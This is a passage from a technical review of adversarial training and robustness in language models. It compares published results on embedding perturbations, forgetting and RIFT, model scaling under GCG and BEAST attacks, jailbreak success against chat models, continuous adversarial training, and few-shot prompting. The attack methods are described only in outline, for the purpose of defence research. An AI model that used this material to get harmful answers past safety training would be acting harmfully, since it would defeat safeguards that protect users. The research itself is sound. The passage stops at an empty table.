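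The gains were also larger on clean questions than on noisy ones for every method, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy widened. For LoRA and swapped words, it grew by 6.5 points. If plain LoRA had scored 60% on clean questions and 45% on those with swapped words (a relative drop of 25%), adversarial training would have raised these scores to 83.6% and 62.1% (a relative drop of 26%). Noisy accuracy would be much higher, but only because the model had learned the task better. This would help a developer with few labels, but it would not show greater effective robustness.

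The noise was mild because Cohen and colleagues again used random edits rather than an attack. With a single edit to each question, adversarial training scored 3 to 8 points higher than plain PEFT and NEFTune. They discarded the best and worst of each method's ten runs in these tests, which hides some of the instability that a developer training a single model would face.

Two experiments come closer to the few dozen examples typical of few-shot transfer. In one, DeBERTa-v3-large learned language inference from 77 sentence pairs taken from fiction, and in the other, a multilingual BERT learned sentiment from 270 sentences in Egyptian Arabic. In both, adversarial training did best on the training genre or dialect and on those the model had not seen. These results appear only in graphs.

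### Typing errors and generated rewrites

Training with small changes to the embeddings did not protect against typing errors. The next table shows results for DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA after training on 1,000 clean examples of BLESS, the word-relation task described earlier.

| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
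| LoRA + random noise (NEFTune) | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| LoRA + embedding step | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| LoRA + embedding step and character edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

The embedding step changed accuracy on misspelled words by less than half a point, well within the variation between runs. Adding character edits to training raised that accuracy by 4 to 6 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The training edits included all three kinds of error in the test, so the gain is evidence of resistance to those errors but not to typing errors in general. Even with this gain, accuracy on misspelled words stayed 17 to 27 points below clean accuracy.

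Cohen and colleagues compared generated rewrites with FreeLB and SMART on tasks where a model writes an answer, using 200 training examples and LoRA. They scored SQuAD by exact match with the correct answer and TweetQA by F1. They report no SMART score for Qwen.

| Model, task and test | LoRA | FreeLB | SMART | Generated rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SQuAD, clean | 58.9 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
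| Llama 3.2 1B, SQuAD, swapped words | 32.4 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SQuAD, clean | 58.0 | 53.9 | – | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SQuAD, keyboard errors | 47.4 | 49.3 | – | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, TweetQA, clean | 68.1 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, TweetQA, deleted letters | 51.6 | 60.6 | 49.5 | 65.6 |

SMART did worse than plain LoRA in all four of its tests. FreeLB clearly helped on TweetQA but lowered clean scores on SQuAD for both models. The generated rewrites did best everywhere, by margins of one point to more than 20.

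The rewrites add a lot of new material to the 200 examples. On TweetQA, GPT-5.2 wrote ten new versions of every example for each of 16 passes, or 32,000 altered texts in total. Cohen and colleagues did not test training on a randomly chosen rewrite instead of the worst one, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing the worst one matters or whether any varied text would have done as well.

### Sixteen examples per class

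Adversarial training had almost no effect with still fewer examples and no restriction on the weights. In *Embedding Hallucination for Few-Shot Language Fine-tuning*, Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with a classifier head on 16 examples per class and compared FreeLB and SMART with their own method.

Their method adds generated embeddings to the training set. A generator network turns random numbers and a class label into a block of vectors shaped like the embeddings of a sentence. A discriminator network learns to tell these from the embeddings of real training sentences, while the generator learns to fool it. The classifier then trains on both real and generated embeddings. The approach is adversarial in a different sense, because the two networks compete with each other and the generated examples need not be hard for the classifier.

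The table gives averages over five random samples. CoLA scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0. MRPC, a paraphrase task, uses F1, and the other scores are accuracies on ordinary test data.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART | Invented embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| CoLA | 36.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 41.6 | 40.8 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
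| MNLI, mismatched | 42.7 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| QNLI | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| QQP | 59.2 | 62.4 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| RTE | 52.9 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 53.4 |
| MRPC | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 78.7 |

FreeLB scored higher than plain fine-tuning on four of the eight tests, and SMART did so on three. On average, FreeLB scored 0.2 points higher than plain fine-tuning and SMART scored 0.7 points lower. Most of these differences are well within the spread between runs, which for plain fine-tuning on QQP had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. The exception is SMART's gain of 6.8 points on SST-2, which is almost three times its standard error.

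On MNLI, QNLI and RTE, the plain model was only 3 to 9 points above chance. The gradient of a model that has hardly learned the task gives little information about which changes to a text would cause errors, so adversarial training had little useful signal. This may also explain why SMART's best result came on SST-2, where the plain model was well above chance. Cohen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with ordinary training.

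The comparison was also uneven, because Jian and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes for their own method and for FreeLB but ran SMART with its default settings. They tested no altered inputs, so the experiment does not show whether FreeLB or SMART made the few-shot models more robust.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, switching to a prompt helped far more than any of these methods. Prompt-based fine-tuning reached 92.7% on SST-2 and 69.7% on MNLI, and adding invented embeddings gave 92.8% and 68.0%. Prompts and adversarial training can work together, as experiments with MVP showed under attack with full datasets, but Jian and colleagues did not combine prompts with FreeLB or SMART.

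### Better accuracy or better robustness

Adversarial training has two aims that call for different perturbations, which causes some of the confusion about it. Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on the full IMDB dataset and on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They perturbed either the embeddings, with up to three gradient steps, or the text itself. They also tried back-translation, which adds copies of the training texts translated into another language and back. This is ordinary data augmentation, because the copies are not chosen to raise the loss.

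The table shows clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over four word-substitution attacks, and the time for four passes through the IMDB data.

| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, ASR | MR, clean | MR, ASR | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 62.0 | 79 |
| Text altered by A2T | 92.6 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 56.1 | 1,601 |
| Text altered by BertAttack | 92.6 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 56.1 | 1,495 |
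| Back-translation | 93.4 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 56.5 | 211 |
| Embeddings, repeated steps | 93.8 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 60.5 | 158 |
| Embeddings, smoothness penalty | 93.2 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 61.5 | 163 |

Adversarial training that altered the text lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on both datasets, but it reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points and took about 20 times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training with repeated steps on the embeddings improved clean accuracy by 0.3 and 1.3 points but made the model easier to attack on IMDB. The ordinary model had an ASR of 63.8% and was correct on about a third of the attacked reviews, so none of these models was safe.

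Training on altered text may work better because the attacks replace words, and only this training shows the model such replacements. The replacements probably also cause the loss in accuracy, since some change the meaning of a text while the training procedure keeps the old label. Translation works on the whole sentence and is less likely to change the meaning, which may be why it caused almost no loss in accuracy.

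Back-translation weakens the case for adversarial training as a whole, because it gave the lowest attack success rate on IMDB and almost the lowest on MR in a fraction of the time. Altinisik and colleagues attribute its success on IMDB to the long reviews, which allow more varied translations.

Whether embedding perturbations improve robustness can depend on the attack. Training with multi-step perturbations lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on IMDB from 59.5% to 43.0% under A2T but raised it from 80.6% to 94.7% under TextFooler. Results also conflict for TextFooler alone. Raman and colleagues made their classifier more robust to it with a single-step embedding perturbation, and Yoo and Qi lowered its ASR on IMDB by training on A2T text, but in Altinisik and colleagues' version of that training, the ASR rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. Differences in perturbation size and attack settings could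 explain these conflicts.

The improvement in accuracy carried over to text from another source only with repeated steps. Models trained on MR and tested on Yelp reviews reached 87.1% accuracy with ordinary training, 88.2% with repeated steps, 81.8% with the smoothness penalty, and between 80.4% and 83.6% with altered text.

The direction of the perturbation may matter less for accuracy than the theory suggests. *PTP* (Chen, Huang and Cheng, 2023) studied soft prompts, a PEFT method that trains a few vectors placed before the input and leaves the model unchanged. The experiments used BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on the full datasets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Averaged over both models and all tasks, plain soft prompts scored 80.3, compared with 82.1 with gradient steps on the embeddings, 81.8 with random noise and 80.6 with text altered by A2T. Random noise gave about four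 fifths of the gain from the gradient. On FewGLUE, the few-shot version of these tasks, the paper reports an improvement of 2.34% over earlier prompt tuning. The tests measured accuracy on ordinary data and its stability between runs, but not resistance to attack.

### The cost of forgetting

Stronger perturbations can make models much more robust, but they can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a form of adversarial training in which a word's embedding can move anywhere among the embeddings of its synonyms. This covers the substitutions that a word-level attack would make, which a small limit on the perturbation's length may exclude. On IMDB, this training raised BERT's accuracy under a word-substitution attack from 38.1% to 74.8%, but clean accuracy fell from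 93.1% to below 80%.

They blame part of this loss on forgetting. Adversarial examples look unlike the pre-training text, so fitting them moves the weights further from their pre-trained values. Adversarial training also takes several times as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues found that the distance between the model's weights and their pre-trained values grew throughout training, and grew more when the loss function put more emphasis on robustness. As the weights move away, the model loses general knowledge of language that would have helped it recognise a reworded sentence.

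Their remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model and rewards the new model for preserving its information. For a group of *N* texts with the same label, let *ŝ*ᵢ be the new model's features for the perturbed version of text *i*, and *t*ⱼ the frozen model's features for the original text *j*. A function *f* scores how well two sets of features match. The additional loss is

$$L_{\text{info}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat{s}_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(\hat{s}_i,t_j)}}$$

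The loss is small when the features of a perturbed text still identify the original among the others. With four texts, if the features kept no information about the original, every match would score the same and the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. Only texts with the same label are compared, because the loss pushes the features of different texts apart, while the classifier needs texts of one class to stay together. Removing this restriction lowered BERT's accuracy under the first attack from 77.2% to 76.1%.

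The next table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under that attack.

| Model and data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Adversarial training + RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.1 / 38.1 | 74.6 / 74.8 | 78.3 / 77.2 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9 / 42.1 | 80.1 / 70.3 | 84.2 / 73.5 |
| BERT, SNLI | 89.2 / 40.1 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 80.5 / 77.5 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3 / 43.4 | 87.1 / 82.6 | 87.9 / 83.5 |

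RIFT improved both measures in all four cases, but it recovered only a small part of the lost clean accuracy. For BERT on IMDB, the gain in clean accuracy may be only 0.2 points, since another table in the same paper gives the clean accuracy of adversarial training without RIFT as 78.1%, not 74.6%. The higher figure is more plausible because a model should not be more accurate under attack than on clean text.

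Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. With BERT on IMDB, RIFT loses 14.8 points of accuracy on ordinary reviews and gains 39.1 on attacked ones. It therefore classifies more reviews correctly overall only if more than about 27% of them are attacked.

Dong and colleagues also tried penalising weight changes, as Utama and colleagues had done to reduce reliance on word overlap. It made little consistent difference. With the penalty, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 74.8% to 73.9% under one attack and rose from 68.3% to 69.1% under another. They argue that the distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave.

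These experiments used full training sets. A few dozen examples would supply even less general knowledge to replace what the model forgets, so preserving the pre-trained features should matter more, but Dong and colleagues did not test this. PEFT leaves most pre-trained weights unchanged, which might be another reason adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models so little. Cohen and colleagues also used far smaller perturbations.

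### Perturbed instructions for writing code

Training on altered text can also appear more useful than it is when ordinary fine-tuning produces most of the improvement. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, trained models to write programs from instructions. They altered the instructions at random with typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense and back-translation, so this too is data augmentation.

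They tested the models on 161 problems from HumanEval, a collection of programming tasks with automatic checks. The table shows averages over six models, two of which are the same model at different numerical precisions. The pass rate is the share of problems that a model solves with its first program.

| Model | Pass rate, original instructions | Pass rate, altered instructions | Mean relative drop |
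|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the pass rate on altered instructions by 20 points, and altered training data added another half a point, which is less than one problem out of 161. The relative drop fell from 12.8% to 8.2%, partly because the pass rate on the original instructions was lower. For the smallest StarCoder model, for example, the relative drop improved from 16.0% to 12.4% even though the pass rate on altered instructions fell from 17.9% to 17.7%.

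The effect varied by model. CodeLlama 7B's pass rate on altered instructions rose from 25.4% to 29.3%, while that of DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model in the study, fell from 45.2% to 42.4%. All the models predate 2025, so the figures don't describe current models, even though the study is more recent.

Typing errors were the most useful alterations in training, and changes to whole sentences had no statistically significant effect. Altering 50% to 70% of the examples gave the best balance between the two pass rates. Turbal and colleagues' experiment used only 10% adversarial samples, and in the code study, shares below 30% also brought weaker gains.

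The study used far more examples than few-shot transfer does. Its standard training set had 30,087 examples, and its smallest had about 7,500. With a quarter or half of the standard data, pass rates on the original instructions were 15% to 25% lower and the relative drop was 20% to 40% larger. Doubling the data to about 60,000 examples reduced the relative drop further for four of the six models, but tripling it mostly gave no additional reduction.

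## Whether larger models are more robust

Experiments so far leave it unclear whether choosing a larger pre-trained model improves robustness when a developer cannot collect more labelled examples. Larger ALBERT models lost a smaller share of their accuracy on adversarial SST-2 but not on MNLI. Larger BERT models did better on text from other sources only for sentiment. Turbal and colleagues' largest models had the highest attack success rates, though those were the only models that used LoRA.

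In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how size affects robustness in models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Size alone did not reliably make a model more robust. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute.

### Six classification tasks and two model families

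The Pythia family has ten models with the same basic design, all pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They gave each model a classifier head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples per task. The table shows the lowest clean accuracy at each size.

| Task | Pythia 7.6M | Pythia 11.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
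|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: is an email spam? | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 86.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmless: which is more harmless? | 59.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| PasswordMatch: are two strings the same? | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | – |
| WordLength: which of two words is longer? | 87.6 | 96.0 | – | – |

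All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a text. The strongest, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), starts with ten arbitrary tokens, uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tries 128 of them, keeps the best and repeats. BEAST builds up 25 tokens one at a time, taking candidates from a separate small language model and keeping those that mislead the classifier most. The third attack tries random tokens. Unlike TextFooler, these attacks leave the original text intact, so they rarely change the correct label. In two tasks they cannot change it, and in the others Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand.

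### Measuring an attack in compute

An attack that runs for more steps succeeds more often, so a comparison of model sizes needs a common measure of effort. Howe and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a computer performs. For a model with *N* weights and a text of *D* tokens, a forward pass takes about 2*ND* FLOPs and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 4*ND*. Pre-training does both for every token, so it takes about 6*ND*.

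One GCG step needs a forward and a backward pass for the gradient and 128 forward passes for the candidates, or about 262*ND*. For ten steps on a text of 500 tokens, the cost as a share of Pythia's pre-training is

$$\frac{10\times 262\times N\times 500}{6\times N\times 3\times 10^{11}} \approx 7\times 10^{-7}$$

*N* cancels out, so ten steps use less than a millionth of the pre-training compute at any model size. The same ten steps take about 1,500 times as many FLOPs on the largest Pythia model as on the smallest, so a larger model takes more FLOPs to attack even if it takes no more steps to fool. Measuring attack compute as a share of pre-training compute removes this effect.

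Attack success rose smoothly with compute. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where *ρ* is the ASR and *κ* the compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. With *a* = 1, for example, an ASR of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would rise to 18% (2 to 9). The slope *a* was usually smaller for larger models, which means that extra compute gained the attacker less. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, size made almost no difference to the slope under GCG.

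### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, larger models were much more robust. GCG's median success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and below 20% against the largest. Given their clean accuracies of 86.1% and 95.5%, this means accuracy under attack was near zero for the smallest and above 76% for the largest.

On Spam, by contrast, the ASR rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights. On WordLength, size had no visible effect. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the effect on Helpful was unclear. Overall, size mattered less for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes and suspect that its huge pre-training dataset also contributed.

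The ASRs can be compared across model sizes but not across tasks, because GCG ran for ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and for only two on the others. Even within a task, some comparisons are not very informative. On Helpful, the smallest and largest Pythia models both had a clean accuracy of 60.9%, so many of their correct answers were probably so marginal that any disturbance could change them.

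Larger models were consistently more robust only in a seventh test, which used safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues counted how often an attack made a model answer a harmful request that it had refused before. The larger the model, the less often this happened. They suggest that larger models learn more from safety training. Differences in clean performance may also explain part of the result. Without any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. The smaller model probably refused many of those requests only narrowly.

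### Fewer rounds but more compute

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained the fine-tuned classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts and added the attacked versions to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the 20,000 clean examples. The number of attacked texts among the 1,000 grew from 200 in the first round to 800 in the fourth, and stayed there.

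On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered the ASR from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size, and clean accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Larger models reached a given ASR in fewer rounds, which Howe and colleagues call better sample efficiency, but they used more training compute in total because each attack and weight update takes more compute in a larger model.

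Models of different sizes improved at similar rates from their starting points, and larger Pythia models often started with a lower attack success rate, so these results do not show that a larger model learns more from each adversarial example. The training schedule also favoured larger models. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, while the training attack grew from 8 steps to 64 over each run. By round 5, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. Stronger training examples may explain some of the larger models' faster progress per round.

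Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack differed from the one in training. After training on adversarial strings at the end of a text, the larger Pythia models also resisted strings placed 90% of the way through it, while the smaller ones improved slowly or not at all. No model resisted strings at the beginning. Models of every size trained on GCG also resisted the weaker BEAST attack. Training on random tokens did little against GCG except in the small models, whose attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%.

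### What sample efficiency means with a few dozen examples

Sample efficiency here is measured in attacked texts, not labelled ones, so an improvement does not necessarily help few-shot transfer. Five rounds use 1,000 newly attacked texts, or about 500 per class if the classes are balanced, but every model had already trained on 20,000 labelled examples before the first round.

A developer with K = 16 on a two-class task has 32 labelled texts. Attacking each about 30 times would produce as many adversarial examples as five rounds do, but they would all be variants of the same 32 texts, and the model could learn to recognise those texts instead of ignoring the added strings. Howe and colleagues did not vary the number of labelled examples, so their results don't show whether a larger model would keep its advantage with so few. The results do suggest that a developer with a large labelled dataset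 could run fewer attacks during training by choosing a larger model, although each attack would take more compute.

### The balance between attack and training

Howe and colleagues tested whether the attacker or the developer gains when both use more compute. They plotted the compute needed to attack a text with a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On Spam, the slope was below 1 at every Pythia size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would only need to double their compute to keep the same success rate after the developer quadrupled the training compute. At a fixed model size, the attack success rate therefore rises when both sides double their compute.

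At the same training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could take more compute than defending them.

That conclusion extends a trend from classifiers with up to about 12 billion weights to much larger models, and the slope was less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, the comparison leaves out an advantage for the developer, who trains once to protect against attacks on any text, while the attacker must spend compute again on each text.

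### Why some studies find that larger models are more robust

Howe and colleagues mention two earlier studies whose results were more favourable to larger models. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that people had somewhat more trouble getting larger chat models to misbehave, and Yang, Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models resisted a word-substitution attack somewhat better.

The range of sizes explains part of the difference. Ganguli and colleagues compared only three sizes, and even if size had no effect, three models would line up in order of size from least to most robust one time in six. Among seven chat models, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that larger models tended to be more robust, but the trend was not statistically significant (a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, *p* = 0.12). The choice of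 task also matters, since size strongly improved Pythia's robustness on IMDB but had no benefit on WordLength. For image classifiers, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steadier trend, with ASR falling by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in weights.

The result also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to make chat models answer harmful requests. They compared an attack that uses gradients, which takes a lot of computation, with one that puts requests into ready-made templates, which takes little. The table gives their results for three Qwen2.5 chat models. A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

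| Model size | Gradient attack: TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Template attack: TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Gradient attack: ASR within ten attempts | Template attack: ASR within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3B | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7B | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The gradient attack cost twenty times as much on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack cost only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects models well against expensive attacks but hardly at all against cheap ones.

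The twentyfold figure overstates the protection, though. The gradient attack runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so its compute per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The largest model has 14 times as many weights as the smallest, so additional steps account for a factor of only about 1.4. The ASR within ten attempts is better evidence that size helps, because it does not depend on the compute per step. It fell by 26 points for the gradient attack and by 5 for the templates.

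Training can affect robustness more than size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after successive stages of its training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after fine-tuning on example answers and on 90% after two later stages. The ASR thus rose by 40 points with no change in model size, whereas it differed by 5 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

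Similar clean accuracy does not guarantee similar robustness either. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports word-substitution attacks on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion weights had almost the same clean accuracy as larger versions and often did as well or better under attack. In several runs, the 11-billion-weight model lost considerably more accuracy than the smaller ones. However, the experiments were designed to find alterations that hurt some models more than others, which may exaggerate the differences. The similar clean accuracy is also surprising for models of such different ability, so the subset may not be typical of MMLU.

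Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found no consistent benefit from size in reward models, which score chatbot answers. They tested models with one, three and eight billion weights, which their developers had trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, apparently without adversarial training. When an attack edited the worse of two answers to make it outscore the better one, the three-billion-weight model was generally the hardest to fool. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score more often in larger models.

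Tamber and colleagues also showed that a weak attack can exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. They attacked a document retrieval model before and after adversarial training against spelling and word-order changes. The drop in attack success rate looked much larger when the attack tried up to 64 versions of a text per step for 128 steps than when it tried up to 256 versions for 512 steps. Using the same weak attack on every model could therefore make a model that only takes longer to fool look robust.

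### Continuous adversarial training of chat models

Howe and colleagues note that a cheaper way of finding adversarial examples for training might shift the balance towards the developer. GCG has to search through tokens. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead, as FreeLB and SMART do for classifiers. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes a version for chat models, with two parts to its loss:

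$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In the first part, *x* is a harmful request, *e*(*x*) its embeddings, *y* a harmful answer and *ỹ* a refusal. *δ** is the perturbation of size at most *ε* that makes the harmful answer most likely. This part trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The second part uses ordinary questions *x*′ with good answers *y*′ to keep the model useful, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

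Why should small changes to embeddings protect against attacks that add real tokens? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a strongly simplified network with one linear attention layer, which predicts a number from *N* examples in its input. An attacker may change the last *M* examples by up to *ρ* each. They prove that the network's error under attack is at most on the order of

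$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant. Here, the *σ*ᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and *σ*_min is the smallest of them.

Suppose there are two singular values, 2 and 0.5, and the attack term *Mρ*²/*N*² is negligible. With *ε* = 0.5, the fraction is about 128. A larger training perturbation of *ε* = 1 lowers it to about 15. Keeping *ε* at 0.5 but making both singular values 1.25, which leaves their average unchanged, lowers the fraction to about 2. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the spread of the singular values.

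The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so a lower value doesn't prove that the error falls. Changing *ε* in training also changes the singular values, which the example holds fixed. The theory also doesn't address how much training data is needed. It minimises the average loss over all possible tasks, as if training data were unlimited, and *N* is the number of examples in one input.

Fu and Wang tested their method on six chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained each model with LoRA for 60 steps, using 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary questions per step. Without the penalty, training took 6 to 17 minutes. The table shows the ASR averaged over six attacks. Usefulness is the share of ordinary questions on which a judging model preferred the tested model's answer to an older reference model's, adjusted for length.

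| Model | ASR, before | ASR, continuous training | ASR, with penalty | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, continuous training | Usefulness, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
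| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Continuous training made every model much harder to attack but also less useful, and Mistral became drastically less useful. Fu and Wang write that their penalty gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. It clearly did for Vicuna, whose usefulness nearly doubled with a small rise in attack success rate (ASR), and for Llama 2, whose ASR halved with almost no loss of usefulness. For Llama 3.1 and Gemma, the penalty made both measures slightly or considerably worse.

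Every run used the same number of training inputs, so the experiment does not show how few would have been enough. The 480 harmful requests are less than half the number of attacked texts in five rounds of GCG training, but the two tasks are very different. Every harmful request had the same correct answer, a fixed refusal sentence, and the models had already learned to refuse many such requests. A few-shot classifier has to learn the task from its few labelled examples, as well as how to resist attacks.

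## When the examples are given in the prompt instead of by training

In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot erase what the model learned in pre-training, and it adds no randomly initialized classifier head that could disturb the model's features. Accuracy can still drop by a third or more, depending on how many examples the prompt contains, which ones they are and how the input is worded.

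### Zero to eight examples

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort news items from AG News into its four topics. They put between zero and eight examples in the prompt, counted across all four topics, and tested each model on the same 200 items. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the topics.

| Examples in the prompt | Gemini Flash Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.3 70B |
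|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 84.5 | 52.5 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| 1 | 89.6 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 87.1 | 84.2 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 69.5 | 78.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, had the highest score of the five models when given no examples. Its score fell 27 points with two examples and recovered to about 78 with five or eight, still 12 points below its score without examples. Llama 4 Scout also did best without examples, but its score fluctuated as the number of examples grew.

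Gemini and GPT-4o-mini improved a little with examples, but the gains were too small to rule out chance with 200 test items. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from a single example, probably because it showed the model what an answer should look like. Its score collapsed again with eight examples, which Dwivedi and Soni attribute to the longer prompt. This explanation is doubtful, because AG News items are only a few sentences long, so eight of them are still a short text for this model.

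The 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B was 86.4 to 94.5 without examples and 57.4 to 69.4 with two, so the choice of test items cannot explain the drop. The choice of examples might explain it, because Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set for each prompt size and their intervals do not include variation between sets.

They propose that one to three examples lead the model to reason about the examples instead of naming the topic, and that five or more examples with short answers return it to the required format. A simpler explanation is that there are four topics, so a prompt with one to three examples leaves at least one topic without any, and the model may favour the topics it has seen. This fits the recovery from two examples to five, but it does not explain why one example did less harm than two. A prompt with four examples, one per topic, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

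### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Part of the fall in accuracy that Dwivedi and Soni first measured came from the parser, a short program that extracts the topic from each answer. The first version could not read many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and counted them as wrong. The second version searches the answer for any of the four topic names and takes the first one it finds. The curve in the previous table uses the second version.

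| Examples in the prompt | Answers the first parser could not read | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|
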